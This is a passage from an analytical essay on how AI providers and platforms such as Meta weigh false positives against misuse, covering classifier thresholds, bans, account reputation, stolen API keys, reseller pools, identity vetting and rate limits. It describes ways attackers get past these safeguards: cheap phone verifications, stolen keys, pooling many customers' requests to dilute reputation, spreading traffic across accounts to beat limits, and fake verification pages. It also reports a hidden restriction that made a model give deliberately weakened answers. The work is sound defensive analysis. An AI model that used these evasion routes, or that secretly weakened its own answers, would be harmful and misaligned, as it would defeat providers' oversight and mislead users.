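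The formula's result depends on whose losses it includes. People who lose their savings to a fraudulent advertisement bear most of H, while Meta loses revenue when it bans an advertiser, honest or not. Reuters found signs that Meta took this revenue into account. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some of the biggest spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

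From 2024, Meta made suspected fraudsters who fell below the 95 per cent threshold for a ban pay more to win its auctions for advertising space, in what the documents call "penalty bids". Fewer people would see their advertisements, and Meta would make up for some of the lost sales by earning more from the ones that still ran. Penalty bids also change the calculation for a ban, because a ban now only has to prevent the harm that remains. If penalty bids stopped half the harm at little cost to honest advertisers, the 95 per cent threshold would imply that a wrongful ban was about 9.5 times as bad as an unchecked fraudster, instead of 19 times.

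Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture of its work against fraud. He said that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, the bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions whether falling reports are a good measure of success, because Meta's own staff had found that the company failed to act on most valid user reports.

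Anthropic went to the other extreme when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, deliberately blocking almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Each false positive also did fairly little harm, since the blocked user got an answer from a less capable model. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000. That is the illustrative provider's base rate, so under the formula the provider would block every session and need no monitor.

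Such a policy can trigger rarely on average but often in a few fields. At launch, Anthropic said that any of Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. Biologists and security researchers were affected most, and most other users would hardly have noticed.

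In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but the classifier would have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and dangerous applications), but does not report its recall.

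### Responses short of a ban

Some responses harm an innocent customer more than others, so each response has its own threshold. A provider can respond mildly to weak evidence and save suspension for strong evidence.

A warning inconveniences an honest customer very little. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules, and for API customers it counts violations across the whole account. Holding back an answer for extra checks, as OpenAI does, is only slightly more inconvenient. OpenAI's API can also pause a single request and send the customer an alert with a reason, such as possible unintended access to data.

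A stronger response to an alarm is to restrict a capability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how this works for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a classifier flags a request for help with breaking into computer systems, an older, less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document someone else wrote can trigger the switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user changes back, which may set off the same alarm because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

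Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Like Meta's penalty bids, this makes people pay if they keep testing the limits. Anthropic does this only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, and it doesn't charge for requests in other categories that it blocks before the model has answered.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a restriction hidden from users originally made the model give deliberately weakened answers to requests related to the development of cutting-edge AI. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. Attackers can't easily adapt to a defence they don't notice, but a researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake would have received weakened answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. After an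 outcry from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

AI companies can verify customers to get evidence that traffic can't supply. Anthropic has programmes for security professionals and life scientists, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber approves a particular person or organisation for particular models. But in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026), users describe losing their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic restricts its services by region, so it may have intended these bans. Such stories still give honest customers a reason to avoid verification, and those who avoid it look more like people with something to hide.

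A mistaken suspension does more harm than any other mistaken response, and suspensions vary in scope and length. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions for suspicious security work, with a seven-day period and a route for appeals. Where safety identifiers let OpenAI suspend a single user instead of the whole organisation, it first sends warnings and has a person review the case. But OpenAI currently has no way to lift the blocks it places on identifiers over biology and chemistry, even mistaken ones, which is a good reason to set a very high threshold for them.

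### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes ban and appeal numbers twice a year in its Transparency Hub. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
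| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

Wrongful bans are hard to count mainly because the owners of about 96 per cent of the accounts banned in the first half of 2026 never appealed. Many were probably spammers who had other accounts ready, but others may have been honest occasional users who didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble. If every ban without an appeal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts, or 0.4 per cent of those it banned. The number rises to 1.2 million if bans without an appeal were wrong as often as the ones it reviewed. Both estimates assume that the reviewers decided every appeal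 correctly.

The ban totals also combine accounts closed for misuse with those closed for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country. Some appeals decided in one period may concern bans from the previous period. The share of bans that are wrong measures precision. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of honest accounts that Anthropic examined and left alone.

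A provider could measure its precision directly by having people re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. Misses are much harder to count because, at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen sessions to find a single harmful one.

### What a wrongful stop costs

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a financial technology company, with an email that accused it of breaking the usage policy but did not say how. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), more than 60 employees lost the chatbot, along with the conversation histories and connections to other software that they used every day. Belo could appeal only through an online form. Its chief executive complained publicly, and Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, explaining that the suspension had been a false positive.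 OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-written entry in a log of AI incidents, classes the case as harm caused by a malfunction.

A second case from that month comes from one anonymous forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, which nobody seems to have confirmed. The writer, alpinisme, worked at an agricultural technology company where about 70 people woke up to suspension emails. Each email seemed to concern only its recipient, so the staff did not realise at first that Anthropic had suspended everyone. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused it. The company's API keys still worked and a renewal bill arrived, but the administrators could no longer see usage or billing. If the account is accurate, the suspension stopped the office staff but not the programs that used the API, which would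 be an odd result if the company had really been dangerous.

Large organisations are especially exposed if one alarm suspends everyone. If 70 employees each run five sessions a day, and each session has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the company has about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm every day. A threshold that is reasonable for one person's session is therefore far too low for a whole company, where C is also much larger. One careless or resentful employee could also get everyone suspended.

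The timing of a stop also matters with agents. A person who loses access mid-conversation can usually remember what they were doing, but an agent may have moved only half the records from one database to another, or changed a program without yet updating the programs that depend on it. OpenAI warns customers with zero data retention that an error can arrive partway through a streamed answer. When Anthropic's API blocks a request, the request ends with a stop reason unless the developer has set up another model to take over, so an agent may halt if its developer didn't plan for this.

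Claude Code's auto mode makes false alarms less disruptive by blocking the flagged action and letting the agent continue. The agent is told why the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks its user. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts down instead.

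## Account reputation and the cost of a new identity

An alarm about an account opened this morning is more likely to be right than the same alarm about the account of a company that has paid its bills for five years. Platforms therefore keep a reputation for each account, an estimate of how far they can trust it given its past.

An account's reputation is usually based on its age, record of violations, payments and connections to other accounts. Stein and colleagues explain that fake accounts on Facebook were younger on average than real ones because Facebook kept finding and disabling them. The fake accounts also lacked trusted friends and had no history of their own. Facebook kept reputations for people who reported spam too, because attackers tried to manipulate the reports.

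In *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed trust and safety staff about advertising fraud for Ofcom, the British regulator. The staff were most confident when a new account shared a device, an IP address or payment details with one they had already removed. They never relied on a single signal, because honest people also move house, share an account with their family and get new bank cards.

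A bad reputation only hurts people who can't easily get rid of it. If a banned spammer can open another account in a minute with the same privileges, the ban only delays the spammer by a minute. A platform can prevent this by making new accounts harder to open, for example by asking for a phone number, a bank card or a passport. It can also give new accounts fewer privileges until they have behaved well for a while, but this restricts honest newcomers too. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that platforms hesitate to act against new advertisers who spend heavily, because a real small business may also spend heavily in its first week. A start-up that has just launched a product built on an AI model may do the same.

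### What it costs to replace a banned account

The cost of bans to an attacker, spread over the work the accounts do, is

identity cost per request = price of an account / requests it makes before the ban

Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone as a rough check that the user is a person. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers receive these codes for customers who want accounts in bulk. The best data on their prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to the index's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 such vendors, ranked them by web traffic and picked several of the largest that publish their prices and stock. A program collects these figures for each combination of country and platform. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock.

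*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analyzes the market for account verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 as $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Worldwide, the average price is $0.08 for Shopify, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

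Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers won't notice that an account posting about American elections was registered in Russia, so the buyer can use whichever country is cheapest. AI providers that block some countries force attackers to use numbers from others, but American and British numbers are among the cheapest in the world.

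Failed verifications raise the price of a working account. The researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers. If a vendor charged the average American price and gave no refunds, a 21 per cent success rate would raise the cost of a working account from $0.26 to $1.24.

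The index also tracks OpenAI, but Cambridge's announcement gives no price for it. OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* lists 12 countries, including India and Nigeria, where new users can confirm their number through WhatsApp instead of a text message. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* reports that the security firm eSentire found more than 400 stolen logins on sale a day, for about $15. The table applies the formula to some of these prices.

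| What the attacker buys | Price | Cost per request over 10 requests | Cost per request over 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, United States | $0.26 | 2.6 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | 49 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Stolen login for an AI service | $15 | $1.50 | 1.5 cents |

The first two rows understate the price of a complete account, which may also need an email address, a disguised internet connection and a bank card. But they show that the provider has most influence through early detection. Moving from American to Japanese prices multiplies the attacker's cost by 19, while catching the account after 10 requests instead of 1,000 multiplies it by 100. Stein and colleagues reasoned similarly about fake Facebook accounts, which become more valuable to an attacker over time. Early detection lowered that value and so the amount an attacker could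 sensibly invest.

Anthropic counted about 400,000 requests from about 1,500 accounts, or roughly 270 per account, in a covert campaign that it attributes to the Chinese company Xiaomi. At American prices, verifying those accounts would cost a tenth of a cent per request.

Such costs matter to spammers and resellers, who need volume and earn little on each request, but hardly matter to an extortionist. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million from one victim's data, so even a $1,000 account would have been a minor expense.

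### When the new account comes with money

Many AI companies give new customers free credit, which can make the price of a new identity negative. An account that costs a few dollars to set up and comes with $100 in credit is worth opening even if the provider closes it the same day.

*Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) reports Collison's estimate that thieves make up one in six new sign-ups at AI firms. They open several accounts and have agents use up the free allowance within minutes, for their own use or for resale. That leaves no time for an account to build a reputation or for an investigator to look at it. Emily Sands, who runs data and AI at the payments company Stripe, said fraud had pushed one start-up's cost of gaining a customer to $500.

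Stripe scores people before they have done anything, using their IP address, email domain and device. One client that blocked the suspicious accounts found that one in three of the remaining prospects became customers, up from one in 25. Stripe sells this service and chose the example, but the figure does suggest that most of that client's trial users had never been real prospects. Growth statistics that include such users may therefore be misleading.

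### Why a stolen account is worth more than a fake one

A compromised account gives an attacker the reputation its real owner has already built. On Facebook, such an account came with friends who trusted the account, and attackers used compromised accounts more sparingly than fake ones, which were easier to replace.

Payment details and special permissions add to an account's value. Gurley and Allen describe the hijacked account of a musician who had bought advertisements years earlier. If a card is still linked, the thief can advertise at the musician's expense. The account's verified status also makes the platform slower to act. Thieves often prefer lesser-known accounts like this one because large companies watch their own accounts more closely.

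An API key can be even more useful to a thief, because the thief can copy it without locking the owner out. The owner's programs keep running, and nothing looks wrong until the bill arrives. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions three such bills, of $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million. According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their own activity, since the provider's records attribute it to the owner.

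In 2026 Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In several break-ins the affiliates also took the victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. An attacker then used one of these keys for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service, continue an attack on a nonprofit and work on a shop for stolen bank cards that posed as a French police website. Anthropic says its systems were never breached and every key came from a customer.

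Three weeks is a long time for an account doing this kind of work to last, and the activist who attacked European political parties lasted a month using only stolen keys. GTG-50020's agents switched automatically from the attacker's own keys to a victim's once they had them, then continued attacking that victim and others at the victim's expense.

A good reputation is therefore more useful as a record of what the customer normally does. It misleads a provider who treats it as a licence. Gurley and Allen's interviewees look for compromised accounts by checking for changes from an account's past behaviour, such as a login from a new country, a different payment card, a jump in spending or a sudden change of subject. If an online shop's key were suddenly used to scan foreign government networks, the change would stand out. It would stand out less on a key used by hundreds of a software company's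 engineers, because that key's normal traffic is already varied.

When a provider finds a stolen key, it should cancel the key but keep the customer's account open, though this may not be enough. Some criminals run fake AI services that persuade people to install malicious software, which copies every login on the computer. Anthropic found that when a victim's keys were reset, the software sent the criminals the new ones.

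Okta's *Free tokens for sale* recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens, which a program obtains by presenting an ID and a secret. Okta sells login systems, so it has an interest in the advice, but the logic is sound for keys left in public code, because a leaked token would be of little use by the time a scanner found it. Developers would still have to protect the secret, since a thief who had it could keep requesting new tokens.

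### Resellers and their mixed accounts

Reseller services, known in China as "transfer stations", pass other people's requests through accounts they have bought, faked or stolen. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian cites one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

In July 2026, Okta examined a reseller called Poison Claude. Its operators collect accounts that hold promotional credit from Amazon's cloud service, which at the time offered new customers $100, plus up to $100 more for completing certain tasks. A customer pays in cryptocurrency, receives a key and changes a setting so that Claude Code sends its requests to Poison Claude. The service forwards each request through an account from its pool and returns the answer. It charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, nearly all of them active.

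Other resellers get access through free trials, stolen cards, disputed card payments or companies' unprotected customer-support bots, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard. The software that spreads requests across the accounts is mostly open source and has legitimate uses. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how account farms, suppliers of phone numbers and brokers of false identities each do part of the work behind the reseller.

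In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified 513 open-source projects, 93 per cent of them created in 2026, that turn free access to AI chat and coding products into an API that other programs can call. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to 64 AI services, and 19 per cent of the routes could choose or rotate between accounts, which let a user combine the free allowances of several accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 banned at least one of the practices involved, but such bans are evidently hard to enforce.

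Many of the customers are probably not criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand to high prices and to regional restrictions that shut out researchers in countries such as China, although those researchers publish at the same conferences as everyone else.

Reputation fails as a signal when a reseller mixes many customers' requests in each account. Suppose a reseller spreads requests from 1,000 customers evenly over 1,000 accounts, and one customer sends 1,000 harmful requests. Each account then contains about one harmful request among many other people's ordinary ones. Each customer's history is scattered across the accounts, so no account's history describes one person.

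Bans also affect the wrong people. Anthropic found an account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. Closing the account cut off all of them, but a reseller with a pool of accounts can move every customer, including the one who caused the ban, to another account.

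Advertising platforms have the same trouble with large agencies and resellers, because they can often only block the whole business, including its honest clients. Gurley and Allen recall that in 2014 AppNexus, an advertising exchange, dropped a third of its customers over suspected fraud. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, but even then its bans don't always last. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in blocked countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

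Fraud by account sellers may help providers a little. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found a marked rise in fake offers of Claude access from January 2026. Okta contacted a seller who wanted $40 for a new account with an AI video service, supposedly safer than a hacked one. The offer was a scam, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers. If half of all offers are fraudulent, a buyer who can't tell which ones are real pays, on average, twice the advertised price for each working account. Established resellers with hundreds of regular users are unlikely to have this problem.

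### Asking customers who they are

A phone number that costs 26 cents is weak identification. Google Cloud requires new customers to register a payment card before they get free credit, but resellers also hold stolen cards. Gurley and Allen's interviewees would stop accepting prepaid cards and other payment methods that a fraudster can use once and throw away.

Checking a government document is stricter but more expensive. One interviewee put the cost at about a dollar per check, compared with half a cent for a text message. The bigger drawback is that honest customers give up, so it makes sense to ask for a document only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's systems can require identification when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that don't provide it. Okta reports that since April 2026 Anthropic has used the verification company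 Persona to ask some new users for an official document and a live selfie.

Verifying an organisation means checking that the business exists and that the customer is authorised to act for it. According to Gurley and Allen, platforms ask for a registration number, compare it with databases of known companies and check that the payment details match. Platforms could also require an email address at the company's own web domain and check how long the domain has had the same owner, since a domain with ten years of history is hard to produce on demand. The interviewees found authority harder to verify, because several people may legitimately act for one company and former employees sometimes keep their access. Registration standards also vary, so fraudsters can set up a respectable-looking firm wherever the rules are loosest.

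End-user identifiers, such as the scrambled IDs that OpenAI asks developers to attach to requests, let a provider track the reputation of people it has no direct contact with. They are only as reliable as the developer's sign-up process. If a tutoring app lets anyone open an account with a throwaway email address, a blocked student can get a new identifier in a minute. A reseller could invent a new one for every request. In these cases, the developer's account is the only identity that is hard to replace, so the provider still has to be willing to hold the developer responsible.

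### Anthropic's case for vetted users in biology

Identity matters most when you can't tell from the text of a request whether it is harmful. Anthropic argues that this is true of much of advanced biology. Research into how a virus evades the immune system can help someone weaken the virus for a vaccine or make it more dangerous. The classifiers let the smallpox-family grant application through because it proposed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge would also help someone strengthen one.

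Skilled people with bad intentions will describe their work as harmless, and those who state a harmful purpose are usually less capable. Some researchers may not know that their work has a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

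Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise:

odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a malicious person would send this exact request than an honest person would. If both would send it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the request doesn't help the provider tell whether the sender is malicious, so only information about the sender can change the odds.

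Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 anonymous people who ask a certain question intend harm, but only 1 in a million vetted scientists who ask it in the same words do. If the threshold for refusing is a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, as in the Fable 5 example, the provider should refuse the anonymous user and answer the scientist.

In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, in projects they described largely as therapeutic. The biological classifier hardly interfered, as intended, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. Another case suggests that classifiers are still useful. A researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks planning work on making bird flu better adapted to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones, whose help the company judged to be mostly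 clerical.

I'm convinced by the first half of Anthropic's argument, that text often can't reveal intent. The second half requires more than an identity check. The Biopreparat scientists would have passed one and answered truthfully about their motives, so vetting has to cover the institution and the programme as well as the person. That is much harder for a company, particularly when the laboratory is abroad.

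### Objections to access by identity

Vetting creates a sensitive record, because it can let a provider link a scientist's passport to their unpublished research. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that some legitimate advertisers may leave rather than verify their identity, because they don't trust platforms with their data.

It also excludes people whose work is harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned both toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, but says it isn't claiming that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. A rule based on nationality or employer will block many harmless researchers for each dangerous one. Some of them will go to resellers, where their legitimate traffic makes other customers' misuse harder to detect.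 The platform for life scientists later added a feature that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, so one provider's strict rules may only move the work elsewhere.

Criminals can also buy identities. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* surveys websites that claim to sell "aged" accounts and accounts that have already passed an identity check. GTG-50020 ran a factory for verified accounts on marketplaces and cryptocurrency exchanges, and automated steps to get past the identity checks. It also lured people to fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. Victims completed a real check with their own face and document, and the criminal then took over the verified session. Requiring a live selfie doesn't prevent this, because the person in front of the camera is real.

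An account can also pass every check honestly and be stolen later. Advertising platforms require special approval for political advertisements, and Gurley and Allen describe a local politician who obtained it for one campaign and then forgot about the account. Thieves want such accounts because nobody is watching them and their authentic history helps them get past classifiers that look for suspicious new accounts. A research group's account with approved access to a biology model could be forgotten in the same way when the group's grant runs out.

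The more an approved account can do, the more it is worth stealing. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. Providers can make theft harder by requiring a physical security key at login, which Gurley and Allen's interviewees ranked as the safest method. Most consumers won't put up with one, but a few thousand vetted scientists might. Approval could also expire with the project it was granted for. While the approval lasts, the provider knows what work to expect from the account and can ask questions if, for example, a vaccine laboratory's account is used for something else.

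## Rate and volume limits

A rate limit caps how much a customer can do in a given time, whether or not the provider trusts them. The provider needs no evidence of bad intent to apply it, and most honest customers never reach it.

Trust and safety teams often call such a limit a velocity limit. To set one, a platform has to choose what to count, over what period and per what unit. It might count messages, new accounts or failed payments, by the second or by the month, for each account, bank card, device, network or company. A bad choice can make the limit useless. If a thief uses one device to test 500 stolen cards with one small payment each, a limit of three failed payments per card never triggers, but a limit of three different cards per device stops the thief at the fourth card. The period matters too, because an account that sends one message a minute passes most per-minute limits but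 still sends 1,440 messages a day.

Limits are most useful before anyone has noticed an attack. Stein and colleagues explain that until Facebook detected an attack and worked out a response, only the attacker's resources and the site's global rate limits limited it. In one phishing attack, detection came in the eighth hour. A limit of 20 messages an hour would have capped each hijacked account at 160 messages in that time.

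### How a token bucket works

The simplest limit counts requests and resets the count every minute. A customer can then send a full minute's allowance just before the reset and another just after it. A token bucket avoids this by restoring the allowance gradually.

Imagine a bucket that holds up to 10 credits and gains one every six seconds. Each request costs one credit. An agent that has been idle can send 10 requests at once, but an eleventh fails. If the agent then waits half a minute, the bucket has five credits and the agent can send five more requests. However the agent spaces its requests, the most it can send in t minutes is

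B + rt

where B is the size of the bucket and r is the number of credits it gains per minute. Here that is 20 requests in the first minute and 610 in the first hour. A large bucket suits agents, which tend to work in bursts, and the refill rate controls the total.

Engineers call the credits tokens. AI companies also measure text in tokens, but these are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes how the company uses token buckets on its API to limit requests, input text and output text per minute. A customer who exceeds a limit gets an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait, so a limit that stops an honest customer does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

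### The limits on Claude

Anthropic applies these limits to a whole organisation, so a customer can't raise them by creating more API keys. The limits rise with an organisation's track record. New customers may start in an "Evaluation" tier with reduced limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The next three tiers also cap monthly spending, at $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and the largest customers negotiate their own terms.

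A separate "ramp limit" controls how fast usage can grow. Each minute, an organisation may exceed its recent peak by at most a fixed step. Suppose a company normally peaks at 20,000 tokens a minute, its rate limit is 500,000 and the step is 10,000. A thief with the company's key would need 48 minutes to reach the full rate, which gives the company a little time to notice.

The reasons Anthropic gives for its limits include misuse, scarce capacity, fairness between customers and accidental overspending. It gave a similar mix of reasons in 2025, when it added weekly limits to Claude subscriptions. It complained to VentureBeat about customers who shared accounts or resold access, and it told subscribers that others were straining its systems by running Claude in the background around the clock. Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* reports that Anthropic expected the limits to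 affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers. Most customers on the largest plan could still expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, but only 24 to 40 hours of the more powerful Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so they could run one Sonnet agent all week, and perhaps a second.

Limiting round-the-clock use is reasonable when capacity is short, but such use is poor evidence of abuse. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied two weeks of requests to a large platform for general-purpose agents. Automatic triggers rather than users started 36 per cent of the tasks, and these tasks ran fairly evenly through the day and night. Most of the recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically ran at least every half hour.

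### More accounts, same volume

An attacker who wants more than a limit allows can open more accounts. The number needed is

N = V / L

where V is the volume the attacker wants per day and L is the daily limit per account. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts. At 26 cents per American phone verification, verifying 3,500 more accounts would cost about $900.

Bans also increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. Over a whole campaign, that number is the total volume divided by the product of L, the daily limit per account, and the number of days an account lasts. Catching accounts ten times sooner therefore has the same effect as cutting the limit to a tenth, without slowing down honest customers.

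### The distillation campaigns

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Many companies do this with their own models. In illicit distillation, a developer covertly collects answers from another company's model. This takes a great many answers, so volume limits should work relatively well against it. Anthropic described several such campaigns against Claude in September 2026 and attributed them with high confidence to Chinese AI developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that a US intelligence advisory named six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims.

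The last column of the table divides Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts and days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day, May–July | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | Over 3 million | 273 | Up to 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
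| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published | Unknown |

The Alibaba campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

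Moonshot's traffic looked different because much of it came from real people. Customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but the company forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed the saved conversations through Claude.

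The figure for Moonshot probably understates how active its accounts were over the whole campaign. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, or about 250,000 a day, which is eight times the rate in the ten-day period. If the same 5,380 accounts had made all of them, each would have averaged about 46 requests a day. The Zhipu figure could be too high. Anthropic links the 273 accounts to a pipeline for extracting Claude's reasoning, and counted about 770,000 exchanges through one part of it. If the accounts made only those exchanges, each averaged about 280 a day.

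### What ordinary use looks like

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of sampled data from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, covering 3.2 million users and 760.5 million model calls, or about 34 calls per user per day. Compared with that rate, the average Alibaba account made about 25 times as many calls, and the average Moonshot account made about a sixth as many in the ten-day period.

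The Copilot average includes people who used the agent only once that week, so it is a low baseline for a working day. Claude Code spending gives a better one. Anthropic puts the average cost at about $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90 per cent of users. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex over about eight months, and their Claude calls cost about 16 cents each at list prices. At that price, $13 buys about 80 calls and $30 about 185. An account with 850 calls a day is still unusual, but it is at about 10 times the average rather than 25 times.

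Some honest sessions are bigger than that. In the same data, the median session had 15 calls that followed from the agent's own use of tools, but 1 per cent of sessions had more than about 1,100. Zheng and colleagues found that the busiest 5 per cent of sessions on their platform produced 56 per cent of the requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness between customers in a year's records of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, most of whom sent few requests. It suggests that the heaviest users may be automated applications, proxy services, agents or routers (programs that choose a model for each request). Proxies and routers can serve either resellers or legitimate businesses, so a provider can't tell the two apart by volume alone.

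The campaigns' averages may hide the same thing. Alibaba's 3 million requests could have come from 3,000 accounts with 100 requests each and 500 accounts with 5,400 each. A limit would then catch the 500 and miss the other 3,000.

A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped the average Alibaba account, along with some programmers on their busiest days. The operators could have avoided the limit by using 6,000 accounts. A limit low enough to restrict accounts that make six requests a day would also prevent a programmer from finishing a typical Copilot session, which takes 15 requests.

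### Which limit is hardest to get round

What a limit counts matters a great deal. The next table uses Anthropic's published limits from December 2026 for the "Start" tier and the Opus 4 models, the family that Alibaba targeted. The limits may have been different during the campaign. For the last two rows, I assume that each request resembles the average Claude call in Zhu and colleagues' data, which had about 8,500 tokens of new input and cost 16 cents.

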